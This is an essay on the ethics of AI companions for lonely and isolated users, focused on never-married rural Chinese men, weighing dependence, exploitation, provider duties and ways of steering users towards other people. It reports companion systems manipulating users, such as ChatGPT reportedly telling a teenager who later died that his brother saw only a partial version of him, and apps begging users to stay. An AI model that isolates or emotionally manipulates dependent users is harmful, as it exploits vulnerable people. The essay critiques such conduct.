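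The risk of withdrawal does not by itself defeat the argument. Suppose a companion keeps a man's loneliness 2 points lower every evening for two years and then closes, and for the next three months he is 2 points lonelier than before he started using it. He has had about 730 better evenings and 90 worse ones. But this count leaves out the risk of suicide, and suicidal thoughts were already common among the never-married men in Guizhou. Even a small increase in that risk could outweigh many better evenings, so a provider that lets such men depend on it has strong reason to avoid sudden changes.

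A more serious objection is that users can lose their remaining ties, which would make the argument's main premise true. A man may start with a brother and two friends, talk to the companion instead of them for three years, and end up with no realistic alternative to it. Some systems have apparently encouraged this. In Senate testimony quoted by Shi and colleagues, Adam Raine's family said that ChatGPT told the 16-year-old, who later died by suicide, that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see".

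The claim that users have "no realistic alternative" to an AI companion is also truer of marriage than of friendship. So the case for accepting dependence is strongest for someone like the XiaoIce user in Jiangxi, who had nobody else to talk to, and weaker for the farmer, who still has a cousin whose roof needs mending.

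## Why isolated users might be owed more than other customers

Suppose the farmer buys the same subscription as a student who sees her friends for 30 hours a week. On an ordinary view of business, the provider owes them both the same honest dealing: it should tell them no lies, deliver what it sold and keep to its terms. The argument that it owes the farmer more has four premises:

1. The provider knows that some of its users have few other people to turn to.
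2. It makes money from their having few others.
3. Its design choices affect whether they go on having few others.
4. Anyone in that position owes more than honest dealing.

The only grocer in a village knows his customers have nowhere else to shop, and he earns more because of it, but how he runs his shop has little effect on whether a second one opens. A physiotherapist who charges by the session has more power over her patient. She knows he can't walk without help, and she decides whether to teach him the exercises that would make the visits unnecessary. If she kept the exercises to herself, most people would think she had wronged him, even if she never lied and he enjoyed the visits.

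### What providers know, earn and control

Some providers know that isolated people use their products, because they advertise to them. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) reproduces two Replika advertisements and describes the app's maker, Luka, as explicitly targeting lonely men and people who experienced childhood trauma. A company that sells a general assistant may know only that some of its millions of users are isolated, but not which ones. It can learn more when a user confides in the assistant. Once the farmer has typed that the companion is the only one he talks to, the system can take that into account, even if no employee reads it.

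Muldoon and Parke argue that companies can profit from prolonging the loneliness they claim to relieve, because users who depend on a companion bring in more revenue and data. They cite an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use from subscriptions, and could earn five times as much with advertising. At 14 hours a week, the farmer would bring in about $22 a year, or $109 with advertising. A company that charges a flat fee needs him to renew, but it gains nothing directly from his fourteenth hour, which adds to its computing costs. With advertising, it would earn more from each extra hour he spends.

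It is less clear whether the provider would lose money if the farmer made friends. In the Stanford survey of Character.AI users, people with small networks were only slightly more likely to use it mainly for companionship, so apparently many people with friends keep using companions. Muldoon and Parke also leave general assistants out of their analysis because the companies that sell them have quite different incentives. The premise about profit therefore seems true of some providers but doubtful for others.

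The premise about design requires only a modest effect. Muldoon and Parke make a much bolder claim, that companions cannot offer genuinely reciprocal relationships and can become an obstacle to forming them elsewhere, as users stop practising the skills that human company requires. Their argument is theoretical and draws on other people's studies, and they acknowledge that not every user is affected. The year-long surveys could not show how much companions reduce contact with other people. Still, a companion that disparages the farmer's cousin would probably affect that friendship differently from one that helps him plan a visit. The premise is much more plausible for friendship than for marriage, because design cannot increase the number of women in his village.

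### Why vulnerability might create duties

Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), and the victim can still benefit from the deal. In its standard example, a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If she values her life at $1 million and the water is worth almost nothing to the seller, she gets 99.9% of the combined gain. Most people would still say that the seller exploited her, so the deal can't be wrong because the seller took most of the gain. The farmer may similarly get a bargain at $22 a year. If a provider exploits him, it probably does so through the companion's design rather than its price.

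The philosopher Alan Wertheimer held that a fair price is what people would pay in a competitive market where neither side took special advantage of the other's ignorance or predicament. His test can be extended to the design of companions. If the farmer had a dozen good companions to pick from and knew how each would respond when he said goodnight, he probably wouldn't choose one that begged him to stay. But the student would choose in much the same way, so the test only protects him from worse treatment than she would accept, and doesn't show that he should get more.

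Robert Goodin's account comes closer to showing that. Goodin thinks exploitation is "playing for advantage" where doing so is inappropriate, and that it violates a duty to protect the vulnerable. The more vulnerable the farmer is, the more the provider would owe under this duty. Wood's *Exploitation* (1995) similarly describes exploitation as making use of someone by taking advantage of a vulnerability, which people generally regard as shameful to do and degrading to suffer. But nearly all trade makes use of somebody's need. A man who sells a sandwich to a hungry customer at a normal price does nothing wrong, so Goodin still has to explain when seeking an advantage becomes inappropriate.

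Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder argue that a person who profits from dealing with someone whose basic needs are unmet should help to meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether somebody buying an apple from a poor stallholder must then pay enough to support her for a day, or for a year. A provider could likewise ask how much it owes the farmer, since it can hardly owe him a whole social life in return for $22.

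Another approach starts from professions that serve vulnerable people. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or a trustee, must put the client's interests ahead of her own in whatever the client entrusts to her. *The Code That Binds Us* (2024) is a framework by Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, mostly researchers at Google DeepMind and Google. They do not apply fiduciary duties directly to AI developers, but they think the moral reasons behind those duties plausibly apply when people come to depend on an assistant for essential needs, and they count love and companionship among basic human needs.

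Full fiduciary loyalty would require the companion to advise the farmer to cancel his subscription if he would be better off without it, just as a good doctor discharges a patient who has recovered. However, the companion lacks a doctor's training and licence, and the farmer came for someone to talk to, not for treatment. He might well resent a companion that treated him as a patient.

A provider's duties may also depend on the role its system plays. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who says he is lonely and has nobody to talk to, and a chatbot that declines to discuss his personal life. The refusal seems reasonable from a maths tutor but wrong from a mental health screener in a wellness app. Replika's slogan is "the AI companion who cares", so its maker has invited people to expect care. Earp and colleagues count the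 role a system is used for as well as the one it was designed for, so the maker of an office assistant could acquire duties to people who confide in it every night.

### A right against social deprivation

In *A Human Right against Social Deprivation*, the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee argues that everyone has a right against a persistent lack of minimally supportive contact with other people. She thinks other rights depend on it, because prolonged isolation can damage people's health, memory and understanding, and someone in that state can hardly use a right to vote. The right is positive, so a person who cannot find company on their own has a claim to help, much as a starving person has a claim to food.

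Some of Brownlee's most striking evidence comes from prisoners in solitary confinement, who are far more isolated than the farmer. But ISRF's *Professor Kimberley Brownlee*, a research funder's description of her project, extends the concern to chronically lonely people who can't change their situation, many of them elderly or disabled.

The right gives the farmer no claim on any particular neighbour. Brownlee proposes a division of labour in which certain people or institutions are responsible for including isolated people, and everyone else has reason to make sure they do. If they fail, the responsibility extends to others who are well placed to help. A provider whose companion talks to the farmer every evening might be well placed to tell him what help exists. But the right is to contact with people, so the companion's conversation could not fulfil it, and a county that gave him an app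 instead of sending a visitor would still owe him a visit.

Alexandra Couto, in *A Right to Opportunities for Meaningful Relationships*, defends a right to sufficient opportunities for close relationships, though not to the relationships themselves. Couto thinks ordinary contact is not enough. A farmer may exchange a few words with a shopkeeper most days and still have nobody to confide in. In practice, the right could mean sending the same social worker each week instead of a different stranger, treating social anxiety, or limiting working hours so that people have time for friends.

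Couto imagines two pills to show why close relationships matter more than everyday contact. The first stops people from suffering when they lack everyday physical and social contact, but they still want and pursue close relationships. The second stops people from suffering when they lack close relationships, so they no longer want or pursue them. She finds the second pill horrifying and the first much less disturbing.

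A companion that left the farmer perfectly content without friends would resemble the second pill, since he would be as isolated as before. The farmer has a chance of friendship, and such a pill would remove his reason to pursue it, though it might be a mercy for a man with no chance of a close relationship.

### Whether consent settles the matter

*Exploitation's grounding problem* (Ferguson 2024) argues that when adults knowingly accept a bad bargain, the other side does not wrong them. Ferguson gave a neighbour an old smartwatch with a fair price of about $75. Since he was free to sell it for $75 or give it away, he argues, he was also free to sell it for an unfairly low $20. By the same reasoning, if the farmer knowingly pays for a companion that serves him less well than it could, his consent makes the deal permissible.

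But fraud, undue pressure and coercion can each invalidate consent. If the farmer renews because he believes the companion's claim to have missed him, his consent rests on a deception. A plea to stay up might count as undue pressure if it stopped him thinking clearly about whether to go to bed. Coercion is harder to establish. On Ferguson's account, a provider that tells him to pay or lose his companion coerces him only if it would be wrong to leave him without one. Brownlee's right doesn't show that this would be wrong, because it isn't a right to a companion and the main duty to meet it falls on others.

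The farmer also accepted the terms in his first week, when he could easily have deleted the app. Manzini and colleagues point out that people often accept terms without reading them and cannot foresee everything they will use an assistant for. They also argue that emotional dependence reduces people's ability to make free and informed decisions. Renewing after a year of nightly conversation is therefore a different choice from signing up. Ferguson's argument is about discrete transactions, and it seems less convincing for a relationship that changes what the buyer wants.

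The farmer's consent is a good answer to the complaint that he gets too little for his money. But it can't excuse hiding from him how the companion works, because his consent depends on knowing that.

### Whether it matters who caused the isolation

On Hillel Steiner's theory, one person exploits another only by gaining from an earlier injustice, whoever committed it. The provider did not skew the sex ratio or draw young women to the cities, but it might still be exploiting the farmer, since discrimination against daughters helped to cause the shortage of women. It might not be exploiting a man isolated by illness, even if he used the same app and was just as lonely. It would be strange if a provider could exploit only one of them.

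The philosopher Matt Zwolinski has a counterexample to theories like Steiner's. A traveller strands herself in the desert through poor planning, and a rescuer demands everything she owns in return for saving her. Zwolinski thinks the rescuer exploits her, even though nobody had done her an injustice. Conversely, if an arsonist burns down a house and a builder charges the normal price to rebuild it, the builder profits from an injustice without exploiting anyone. Philosophers still disagree about such cases, but the cases seem to support Goodin, who holds that the duty to protect vulnerable people applies whatever made them vulnerable.

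The objection does limit what the provider owes, because the provider has no duty to compensate the farmer for a shortage it didn't create. But it is responsible for whether its companion keeps him dependent, just as a physiotherapist who didn't break her patient's leg is responsible for whether her treatment keeps him dependent on her.

### Whether helping someone can wrong them

A provider can normally decline to serve the farmer at all, so it is unclear how it could wrong him by selling him something that leaves him better off. This doubt is based on the non-worseness claim, according to which dealing with someone can't be morally worse than not dealing with them, provided that one has a right not to, both sides benefit and consent, and nobody else suffers.

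Most theorists of exploitation doubt the claim, including Wertheimer, whose work helped make it prominent. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* argues that some consistent and intuitive ethical positions do not require it. The claim's conditions may also not hold for AI companions. The farmer's consent may be invalid, nobody knows whether he will be better off after several years, and if he stops visiting his cousin, the cousin loses company too.

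Even where the conditions hold, some duties apply only to people who choose to get involved. Nobody has to adopt an orphan, but if a couple adopt a boy and treat him as a servant, they wrong him, even if he was worse off in the orphanage. The comparison isn't perfect, because the boy, unlike the farmer, can't consent. Ferguson raises the deeper problem that if the farmer has a right to fair treatment because it serves his interests, he should also have a right to be served, since being turned away would be even worse for him. Defenders of conditional duties need to explain why he has only the first right.

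One could instead accept the non-worseness claim and conclude that ignoring vulnerable people is worse than it looks. A provider that screened out lonely applicants to avoid responsibility for them would be at fault. Such screening is also a practical danger, because owing more to isolated users gives a provider more reason to turn them away.

Even if a provider wrongs the farmer, it doesn't follow that a government should ban the product. Wood warned that stopping an exploitative deal can leave the vulnerable person worse off, and the "better than nothing" argument is most persuasive on this point. He suggested redistribution as another remedy, since people with more resources are harder to exploit. For the farmer, this might mean better transport and somewhere to meet his neighbours. A narrow rule could also help. If the law forbids a lone rescuer to charge a fortune, he may settle for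 a reasonable fee. Banning companion apps from begging users to stay would probably work the same way, since the wellness app Flourish already does without such messages.

### Three possible duties

The provider might have duties not to damage the farmer's other relationships, to be candid and provide continuity, and to help him find company. These duties depend on different parts of the argument, so someone who rejects one could still accept the others.

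The duty not to damage the farmer's relationships rests only on the ordinary duty not to harm people and the premise that design can affect those relationships. It applies whether or not the provider profits from his isolation. The provider has the same duty to the student, but it should take more care with the farmer, who has fewer friends to lose. Meeting the duty depends mainly on how the companion behaves, and it should not belittle the farmer's cousin or claim that nobody else understands him.

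A companion doesn't have to defend every relationship a user has. Brownlee counts a life among brutal or degrading people as a form of social deprivation, so a companion could rightly help a user get away from a violent brother.

The company owes the farmer candour mostly as a matter of honest dealing. Couto suggests that most people would stop valuing a friendship for its own sake if they learned that the friend was paid to pretend. The farmer may feel differently about a companion, but he can decide only if he knows what the company trains it to do and that the company can change it overnight. The company should tell him this before he pays, and the companion should answer truthfully when he asks whether it really missed him.

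A provider that knows people depend on its service owes them continuity as well as honest dealing, and the case is stronger if it encouraged them to depend on it. A charity that made no money from its companion would still owe its users a warning before closing it. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a visually impaired person who turns down a programme that would help them get around the city, because an AI assistant already does so. If the developer withdraws the assistant, the person has lost both. Similarly, the farmer might let a friendship lapse because he expects the companion to be there next year.

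Manzini and colleagues conclude that developers who end a service should take steps to reduce the harm to users. That can't mean running it for ever, but reasonable notice, a copy of their conversations and help moving to another service seem fair. A bankrupt company might be unable to provide even these, so the state may need to make providers set money aside.

The duty to help him find company depends on nearly the whole argument, and the main responsibility probably lies with the state. A provider can't create neighbours or run a bus service, and it often won't know which local groups would welcome him. But if it could help him find friends at little expense and doesn't because it fears losing his subscription, it treats him much as the physiotherapist treats her patient. The case is stronger against a provider that advertises its companion as a remedy for loneliness.

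At a minimum, the system should help when he asks how to make up with his cousin. Whether it should raise the subject itself is harder to say, because Couto's right is a right to opportunities, and a man who has them is free to decline them.

### No claim to a partner

A right against isolation does not imply a right to a wife. In *The Right to Sex* (2021), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues that nobody is owed sex. A right to sex would give someone else a duty to provide it, and nobody has that duty. She also thinks that politics shapes whom people find desirable, so we can criticise patterns of exclusion without telling anyone whom to sleep with.

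The same reasoning applies to marriage. If every bachelor in the Guizhou villages had a claim to a wife, most of the claims would go unmet or be imposed on women from elsewhere, and the few unmarried women nearby would lose their right to refuse. A claim to opportunities for friendship would not force anyone into a relationship.

Stephanie Collins, whose work Couto describes, proposes a more modest duty: people should consider why they prefer some intimate relationships to others, and revise their reasons if those leave some people without any intimacy. A family that rejects every man with a limp as a husband for their daughter would have to reconsider its reasons, though she could still refuse to marry.

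An AI partner avoids the problem of obliging women, and the farmer can be free to buy one without having a claim to it. But a state that handed out AI girlfriends would not give unmarried men the children and the person who has chosen them that many of them want. Muldoon and Parke worry that companions with the personality of a docile, endlessly available woman could change what users expect of real women. They present this as a risk rather than a measured effect, but it is a good reason not to let a companion encourage the idea that women owe its user anything.

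Being unable to marry is still a significant loss. The farmer may also have a justified complaint about the poverty and poor schooling that helped keep him single, but that complaint is against the state, not the women who married someone else.

### Whether duties attach to groups

Marriage-excluded men are a group, but the rights that Brownlee and Couto describe belong to individuals. A state can help the group without identifying its members, for example by running a bus to the county town that anyone can use. A provider that wanted to treat these men differently would have to infer who they were from details such as age, sex, location and spending.

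Software meant to identify isolated, marriage-excluded users would often get this wrong. Suppose an app has a million users, of whom 20,000 (2%) belong to this group. If the software correctly identifies 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it will flag 16,000 of the right people and 49,000 others. About three-quarters of the people flagged would not belong to the group, and the software would miss 4,000 who did.

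A happily single man might be insulted if his companion consoled him for having no wife. A gay man who hides his sexuality could face worse if the software guessed why he was unmarried and his family saw the result. Even a correct guess could hurt a man by confirming that a company regards him as unmarriageable. The provider might also share the data. Muldoon and Parke cite a Mozilla Foundation review of 11 romantic chatbot apps, which found that more than 90% sold users' data to third parties.

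Manzini and colleagues leave open whether design should vary with users' demographics, such as age, and caution that who counts as vulnerable often depends on context. Studies of companion users so far give providers little basis for treating marriage-excluded men as a separate class.

A provider can meet most of its duties without profiling anyone. It can stop its companions from disparaging users' friends and warn every user before a service closes, with little burden on users who aren't isolated. If an isolated person needs something different, the system can respond to what he has told it. A man who says he has nobody else to talk to has revealed more about his situation than his age and postcode could, and he can correct the companion if it gets this wrong.

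## Steering users towards other people

Once the farmer has told his companion that he talks to nobody else, the provider has to decide how hard the system should push him towards other people. The push could range from a notice on the screen to a plan to use the companion less. The table lists six methods, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What the farmer might see | Intended effect |
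|---|---|---|
| Reminders and time limits | A notice that the companion isn't human, or that he has been chatting for two hours | Loosens his attachment, or interrupts a session that he would have let drift on |
| Asking about people in his life | "How is your cousin getting on with the roof?" | Keeps the cousin in mind and gives the farmer a reason to find out |
| Rehearsing a difficult conversation | A practice run at apologizing to his brother | Makes him less afraid of saying the wrong thing |
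| Suggesting a contact or group | "There's a card game on Thursday. Would you go?" | Turns a vague wish for company into one definite step |
| Introductions | An offer to put him in touch with another user nearby who has also agreed to it | Provides someone to talk to, which the other methods assume he already has |
| Planned reduction | An agreement to go from 14 hours a week to 7 | Frees his time, and sends him to people for things he would have asked the companion |

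Researchers seem to have tested only rehearsal and reduction against a control group, and neither test was about companion apps.

### Reminders and time limits

New York and California require chatbots to remind users that they aren't talking to a human. The theory is that people will become less attached if they remember that the chatbot can't feel anything. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who doubt this. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge or tease them, and confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder might strengthen the bond.

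Reminding users that a companion isn't a person could also hurt them. The farmer would learn nothing from such a notice about his only confidant, and it might make him feel more alone. The two researchers fear that, in the most extreme cases, a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who longs to join the companion in its own reality.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo did not test reminders on anyone. Their argument relies on research about attachment, and it's unclear whether reminders help or hurt on average. A provider with a million users could find out in a few months by showing reminders to a random half of its users. Until then, it would be sensible to keep reminders out of the most emotional conversations, where the two researchers think the risk is greatest.

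Other reminders suggest a break. ChatGPT shows them during long sessions, according to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, and China's rules require one after two hours of continuous use. The farmer averages two hours a night, or 14 hours a week, so the Chinese reminder would appear about when he was going to bed anyway.

Users also learn to ignore such notices. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of on-screen warnings for people who use ChatGPT or Claude, cites research in which people paid less and less attention to repeated security warnings. It recommends cutting redundant warnings and letting users control how often they appear. A hard time limit is more difficult to ignore, but it could cut a man off during a crisis. Unless the farmer has somewhere to go, he will probably spend the break watching television.

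### Questions, rehearsals and suggestions

If the companion asks about the farmer's cousin, the farmer may call the cousin just so he can answer. But the question also keeps the farmer typing, so a provider could use it to prolong sessions and call that steering. Researchers would have to count the farmer's visits to his cousin to find out which effect the question has, and no trial seems to have done anything like this.

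Rehearsing a difficult conversation has better support, since it made people in Elizabeth Dunn's experiment more likely to go through with the conversation. It might help the farmer if he has fallen out with his brother, but it offers much less to a man who has nobody to make up with.

If the companion suggests a particular person or group, the farmer doesn't have to work out what "you should get out more" means in his village. But this requires local knowledge. If the companion sends him to a regular card game that stopped last winter, he may not take its next suggestion. The closest this method has come to large deployment is a robot for older people.

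### ElliQ in New York State

ElliQ is a lamp-like tabletop robot made by Intuition Robotics. It starts conversations several times a day, offers music and games, gives health reminders and places video calls to relatives. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* notes that ElliQ also encourages people to keep in touch with family and friends.

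New York's Office for the Aging had handed out roughly 900 ElliQ robots by July 2024, at a cost of about $700,000 a year, according to The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024). That is nearly $800 a year per robot, if all of them were still in use. The office reported that 95% of users found ElliQ "helpful in reducing loneliness and improving well-being".

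*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) describes the New York result as "a 95% reduction in loneliness", which is a different claim from users saying that ElliQ helped. A widow whose score on the 20-item UCLA scale fell from 60 to 57 could truthfully say that it had helped, but her score would have dropped by only 5%. The New York sample was 107 people who had kept the robot for at least 30 days, so it leaves out anyone who gave up in the first month. There was no control group, so the result can't show how lonely these users would have been without the robot.

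Broadbent and colleagues, who include the maker's chief executive, also report a wider survey of 278 users. Of the 173 who answered, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them, but only 56% agreed that it helped them connect to other people. The second result matters more for steering, and it suggests that a robot can comfort people without helping them connect to others.

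Even these figures may be too high. The robot itself asked the questions, which may have made some people reluctant to criticize it, and the people who answered had used it on more days than those who didn't. If none of the 105 who didn't answer would have agreed, the shares would fall to 50% and 35%. Intuition Robotics' *The Results Are In* describes a survey with the same numbers of people and claims that ElliQ reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents. The company probably included people who agreed only somewhat in that figure.

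Broadbent told The Robot Report that the next step would be a randomized trial, in which half the participants got ElliQ and half something else. Such trials matter because uncontrolled studies of talking machines tend to look encouraging. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, for example, describes a study of 291 older people living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker became less lonely over two months, but the participants chose how often to use it.

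The randomized evidence is limited. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials, with 95 people in the intervention groups and 95 controls. It estimated that loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so it remains almost entirely unclear whether these agents reduce loneliness.

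*Digital bridges to social connection* found that robotic pets reduced loneliness in two studies, while conversational robots made no clear difference in two others. Perhaps a robotic seal in a care home gives residents something to talk about with each other.

A proper test of steering would compare a companion that encourages human contact with an otherwise identical one that doesn't. There seems to be no published trial of this kind.

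### Introductions

A provider could also find the farmer somebody to talk to. It may have other isolated users in the same county, and it could offer to connect any two who both agree.

Li's experiment comes closest to testing this. It found that texting with a fellow student eased loneliness more than texting with a chatbot did. The students had all just started at the same university. Two bachelors from neighbouring villages might have as much in common, though they might be ashamed of being unmarried.

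Introducing two men to each other exposes them to more risk than suggesting that they meet other people, because one of them may be a swindler. A provider that matched strangers would have to check identities and act on complaints, as a dating service should.

A companion could also connect users with people they already know, or with trained staff. *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* describes a trial of this kind among lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in and around Tokyo. Researchers gave 36 of them a small humanoid robot for four weeks while another 37 waited. Human operators took part in the conversations, so any benefit could have come from either the robot or the operators.

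### Planned reduction

The best experiment on cutting back on AI studied ordinary ChatGPT users. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 to go without AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked the most common services.

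The people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the control group by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw people in person more often (by 0.18) and felt better supported (by 0.10). Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. It was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but did not depend on how much time they spent on ChatGPT each day.

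Some participants wrote that they had turned to people for help they would normally have sought from AI, for instance by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. But only 7.7% of the written responses mentioned this, and 42.3% described little or no change in their social lives.

The result is weaker than it looks. Participants knew how long they had agreed to abstain, and the two-week group stood to earn $80 for it, compared with $5.71 for the control group. Some may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted. About 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of the others, though adjusting for this gave similar estimates.

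It is also a poor guide to what would happen to the farmer. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, and many evidently had relatives or colleagues to ask instead. The farmer had little human company even before he started using his companion, so giving it up might mostly leave him with empty evenings and without the relief he gets from talking to it.

A gradual plan seems safer. He could give up one evening a week with the companion, starting with the evening his cousin plays cards, and take that evening back if the game went badly. Nobody seems to have tested a plan like this with companion users.

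Steering users towards other people would only work if the companion made it easy for them to cut back. The interview study *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes a woman whose companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Spending less time with a companion like that could feel like neglecting someone.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

Two of the largest AI developers have published rules on users' relationships with other people, though they wrote them for general models rather than companion apps. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec prohibits any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions" (OpenAI, 2025). This is a root-level rule, so neither users nor outside developers can switch it off.

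In one of the Spec's examples, a user feels like giving up on friends who never understand him. In the approved reply, the assistant sympathizes, warns that cutting everyone off might leave him lonelier, and asks whether he has told his friends how he feels or could talk to someone else he trusts. In the reply to avoid, the assistant agrees that people let you down and invites him to focus on what he has with it.

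*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how its models should behave, accepts forms of reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. The document also warns against training a model to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, because the model might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person's needs.

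The two documents could lead to different judgments about a man who has friends but decides, after thinking it over, that he prefers his AI companion. If the companion has weakened his desire for human company, it breaks OpenAI's rule even if he approves. Under Anthropic's test, his considered approval counts in the companion's favour, although Claude may also infer that a user's dependence isn't in their interest.

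Neither document solves the farmer's problem. OpenAI's sample reply assumes the user has friends or someone else he trusts, and Anthropic's passage doesn't explain how to care about a user's other sources of support when he has none.

Written rules also describe what developers intend, which can differ from what their models do. In October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to encourage offline contact when someone treated it as a main source of emotional support. The company reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards, according to Search Engine Journal. These figures come from OpenAI's internal evaluations and clinicians' reviews, so they don't show whether any users sought out other people.

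### A man of 36 in a Guizhou village

According to counts that village leaders gave Zhou and Hesketh, the average village had about 21 unmarried men in their thirties and one unmarried woman. An AI companion could steer a never-married man of 36 in one of these villages towards marriage, towards friends and relatives, or towards moving away or paying a marriage broker.

If the companion coaches him and the other 20 men to court the one unmarried woman, she will have to refuse at least 20 of them. Coaching them to persist after she refuses would be even worse for her. He might do better with a widow or a divorced woman in another township, and a companion can reasonably help him write to someone who has shown an interest. But it shouldn't treat marriage as the goal for every man in his position.

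Friendship could work for all 21 men, since they make 210 possible pairs. The companion might suggest that one of them invite two others round to watch a match, or help his brother with the harvest and stay for dinner. He could also become close to his nieces and nephews. None of this would require a woman to marry against her will, though it might mean more cooking for his sister-in-law.

Time with relatives can be difficult, too. If a user's mother asks at every meal why he hasn't found a wife, eating with her more often may make him feel worse. The companion could help him work out what to say to her, or suggest he see more of his brother instead.

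Moving to a city could improve the lives of many men at once, because cities offer better wages and people who may not think a single man of 36 is a failure. It would do less for their chances of marriage. A man with only primary schooling would probably earn too little to attract the educated single women in the richest cities, and if many men like him moved, there would be a shortage of women for them there too. He would also leave behind his friends and perhaps his parents, who may have nobody else to look after them. A companion could help him find out what a job really pays and whether a former classmate could put him up for a month before he decides.

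Paying a broker to bring in a bride from elsewhere is the most dangerous option because of the scams and trafficking in that trade. The woman faces the greater risk, since she could lose her freedom while the man might lose his savings. A companion can't tell from the man's messages whether she has agreed to the marriage.

The companion therefore shouldn't recommend brokers who supply brides, or help him negotiate a price for one. If he brings up the idea, it could warn him about a fee that guarantees a bride, a woman he is never allowed to talk to alone, or someone else holding her identity papers. A local matchmaker who introduces two people and leaves both free to say no is much less worrying, though she can't help many of the 21 men either.

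### Futility, paternalism and rejection

Steering users towards other people may seem pointless for those who need company most. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) points out that some people are lonely because of structural conditions such as stigma, geographic isolation, disability or precarious work schedules. A chatbot can't remove any of these. Suggesting an evening class to a farmer whose last bus leaves at four only reminds him that he can't go.

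This objection is mostly right about marriage in the Guizhou villages. It is weaker about friendship, because 20 other bachelors live nearby and some probably want company too. Where a man has nobody nearby, the companion should stop suggesting people and keep him company. The remedy then is better transport, which has to come from whoever runs the buses.

Some users will find steering patronizing. Broadbent and colleagues report that ElliQ surprised or annoyed some people by starting conversations. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites studies in which older people saw unprompted robots as intrusive, rude or a threat to their independence. A man whose relatives have told him for 20 years to get out and meet someone may not want an AI companion to tell him the same thing.

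But users can ask for steering. If the farmer tells his companion to pester him until he rings his brother, doing so serves his own plan. If he hasn't asked, the companion could suggest the call once and accept his answer, as a tactful friend would. The objection is much stronger against a companion that keeps raising the subject after he has said no.

Steering can also lead a fragile person into a painful rejection. Suicidal thoughts were common among the never-married men in the Guizhou survey, so a provider has to take the risk of even one such rejection seriously.

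The risk of rejection depends a lot on what the companion suggests. Suppose each of four acquaintances has a 40% chance of accepting an invitation to play cards. The chance that all four refuse is about 13%, and a neighbour who is busy that day isn't rejecting the user. A marriage proposal is less likely to be accepted, and a refusal hurts more. So the companion should start by suggesting small requests to people who have been friendly before.

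A companion may also be able to help after a rejection. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which a single session with a chatbot that challenged people's beliefs about their breakup reduced their distress seven days later, compared with a control group that only completed assessments. A smaller advantage seemed to persist after a month. Some participants found the chatbot's directness uncomfortable. All the participants had been in a relationship, and the control group received no help, so the trial is only weak evidence that a companion could console a man whom nobody has ever accepted.

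### Hostile families and communities

Some users are in danger from the people around them, and can be isolated even in a village full of relatives. If a gay man's family throws him out after a companion encourages him to open up to them, the companion has helped cause the loss of both his home and his relatives. A transgender woman whose parents insist that she is their son may be safer confiding in a companion than in them.

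The companion can also steer users towards people outside their family. It could ask who already knows about the user's situation and has been kind about it, or suggest a helpline, an online group or an organization in a distant city. It should ask whether a person is safe before suggesting that the user confide in them. It should also keep such suggestions out of notifications, because a message about a gay support group could appear on a locked phone while the user's brother is holding it.

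It can be hard to tell a hostile family from one having an ordinary quarrel. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes a user whose parents didn't support her going to a concert. Her companion replied that they might not understand how precious that kind of emotional fulfilment was to her. In an argument about a concert, this reply could slightly distance a daughter from her parents. If a gay man's parents had threatened to disown him, the same words might be true and comforting.

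In both cases the companion hears only the user's side, so it would do better to ask what the parents have said and done before defending or condemning them.

### When steering respects the user

The farmer should be able to choose whether the companion steers him towards other people. In the first week, it could ask whether he wants this encouragement, and whether to offer it once a week or only when he brings the subject up. It could let him change the setting at any time. It might also ask again after six months, since his first answer will be a poor guide to what he wants after a hundred evenings of conversation.

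The companion's suggestions also have to be realistic. Before it proposes anything, it should find out whether there is anyone the user would like to see more of, whether he can get to them and what happened the last time he tried. If he says there is nobody, it should believe him unless he has already mentioned someone.

The companion shouldn't withdraw support to put pressure on the farmer. If it turned cold until he rang his cousin, it would be exploiting his dependence just as much as a companion that begs him to stay up. OpenAI's Model Spec already bars the assistant from ever quitting a conversation about mental health. An agreed plan to cut back is different, provided he can suspend it on a bad night and the companion doesn't make him feel he has failed.

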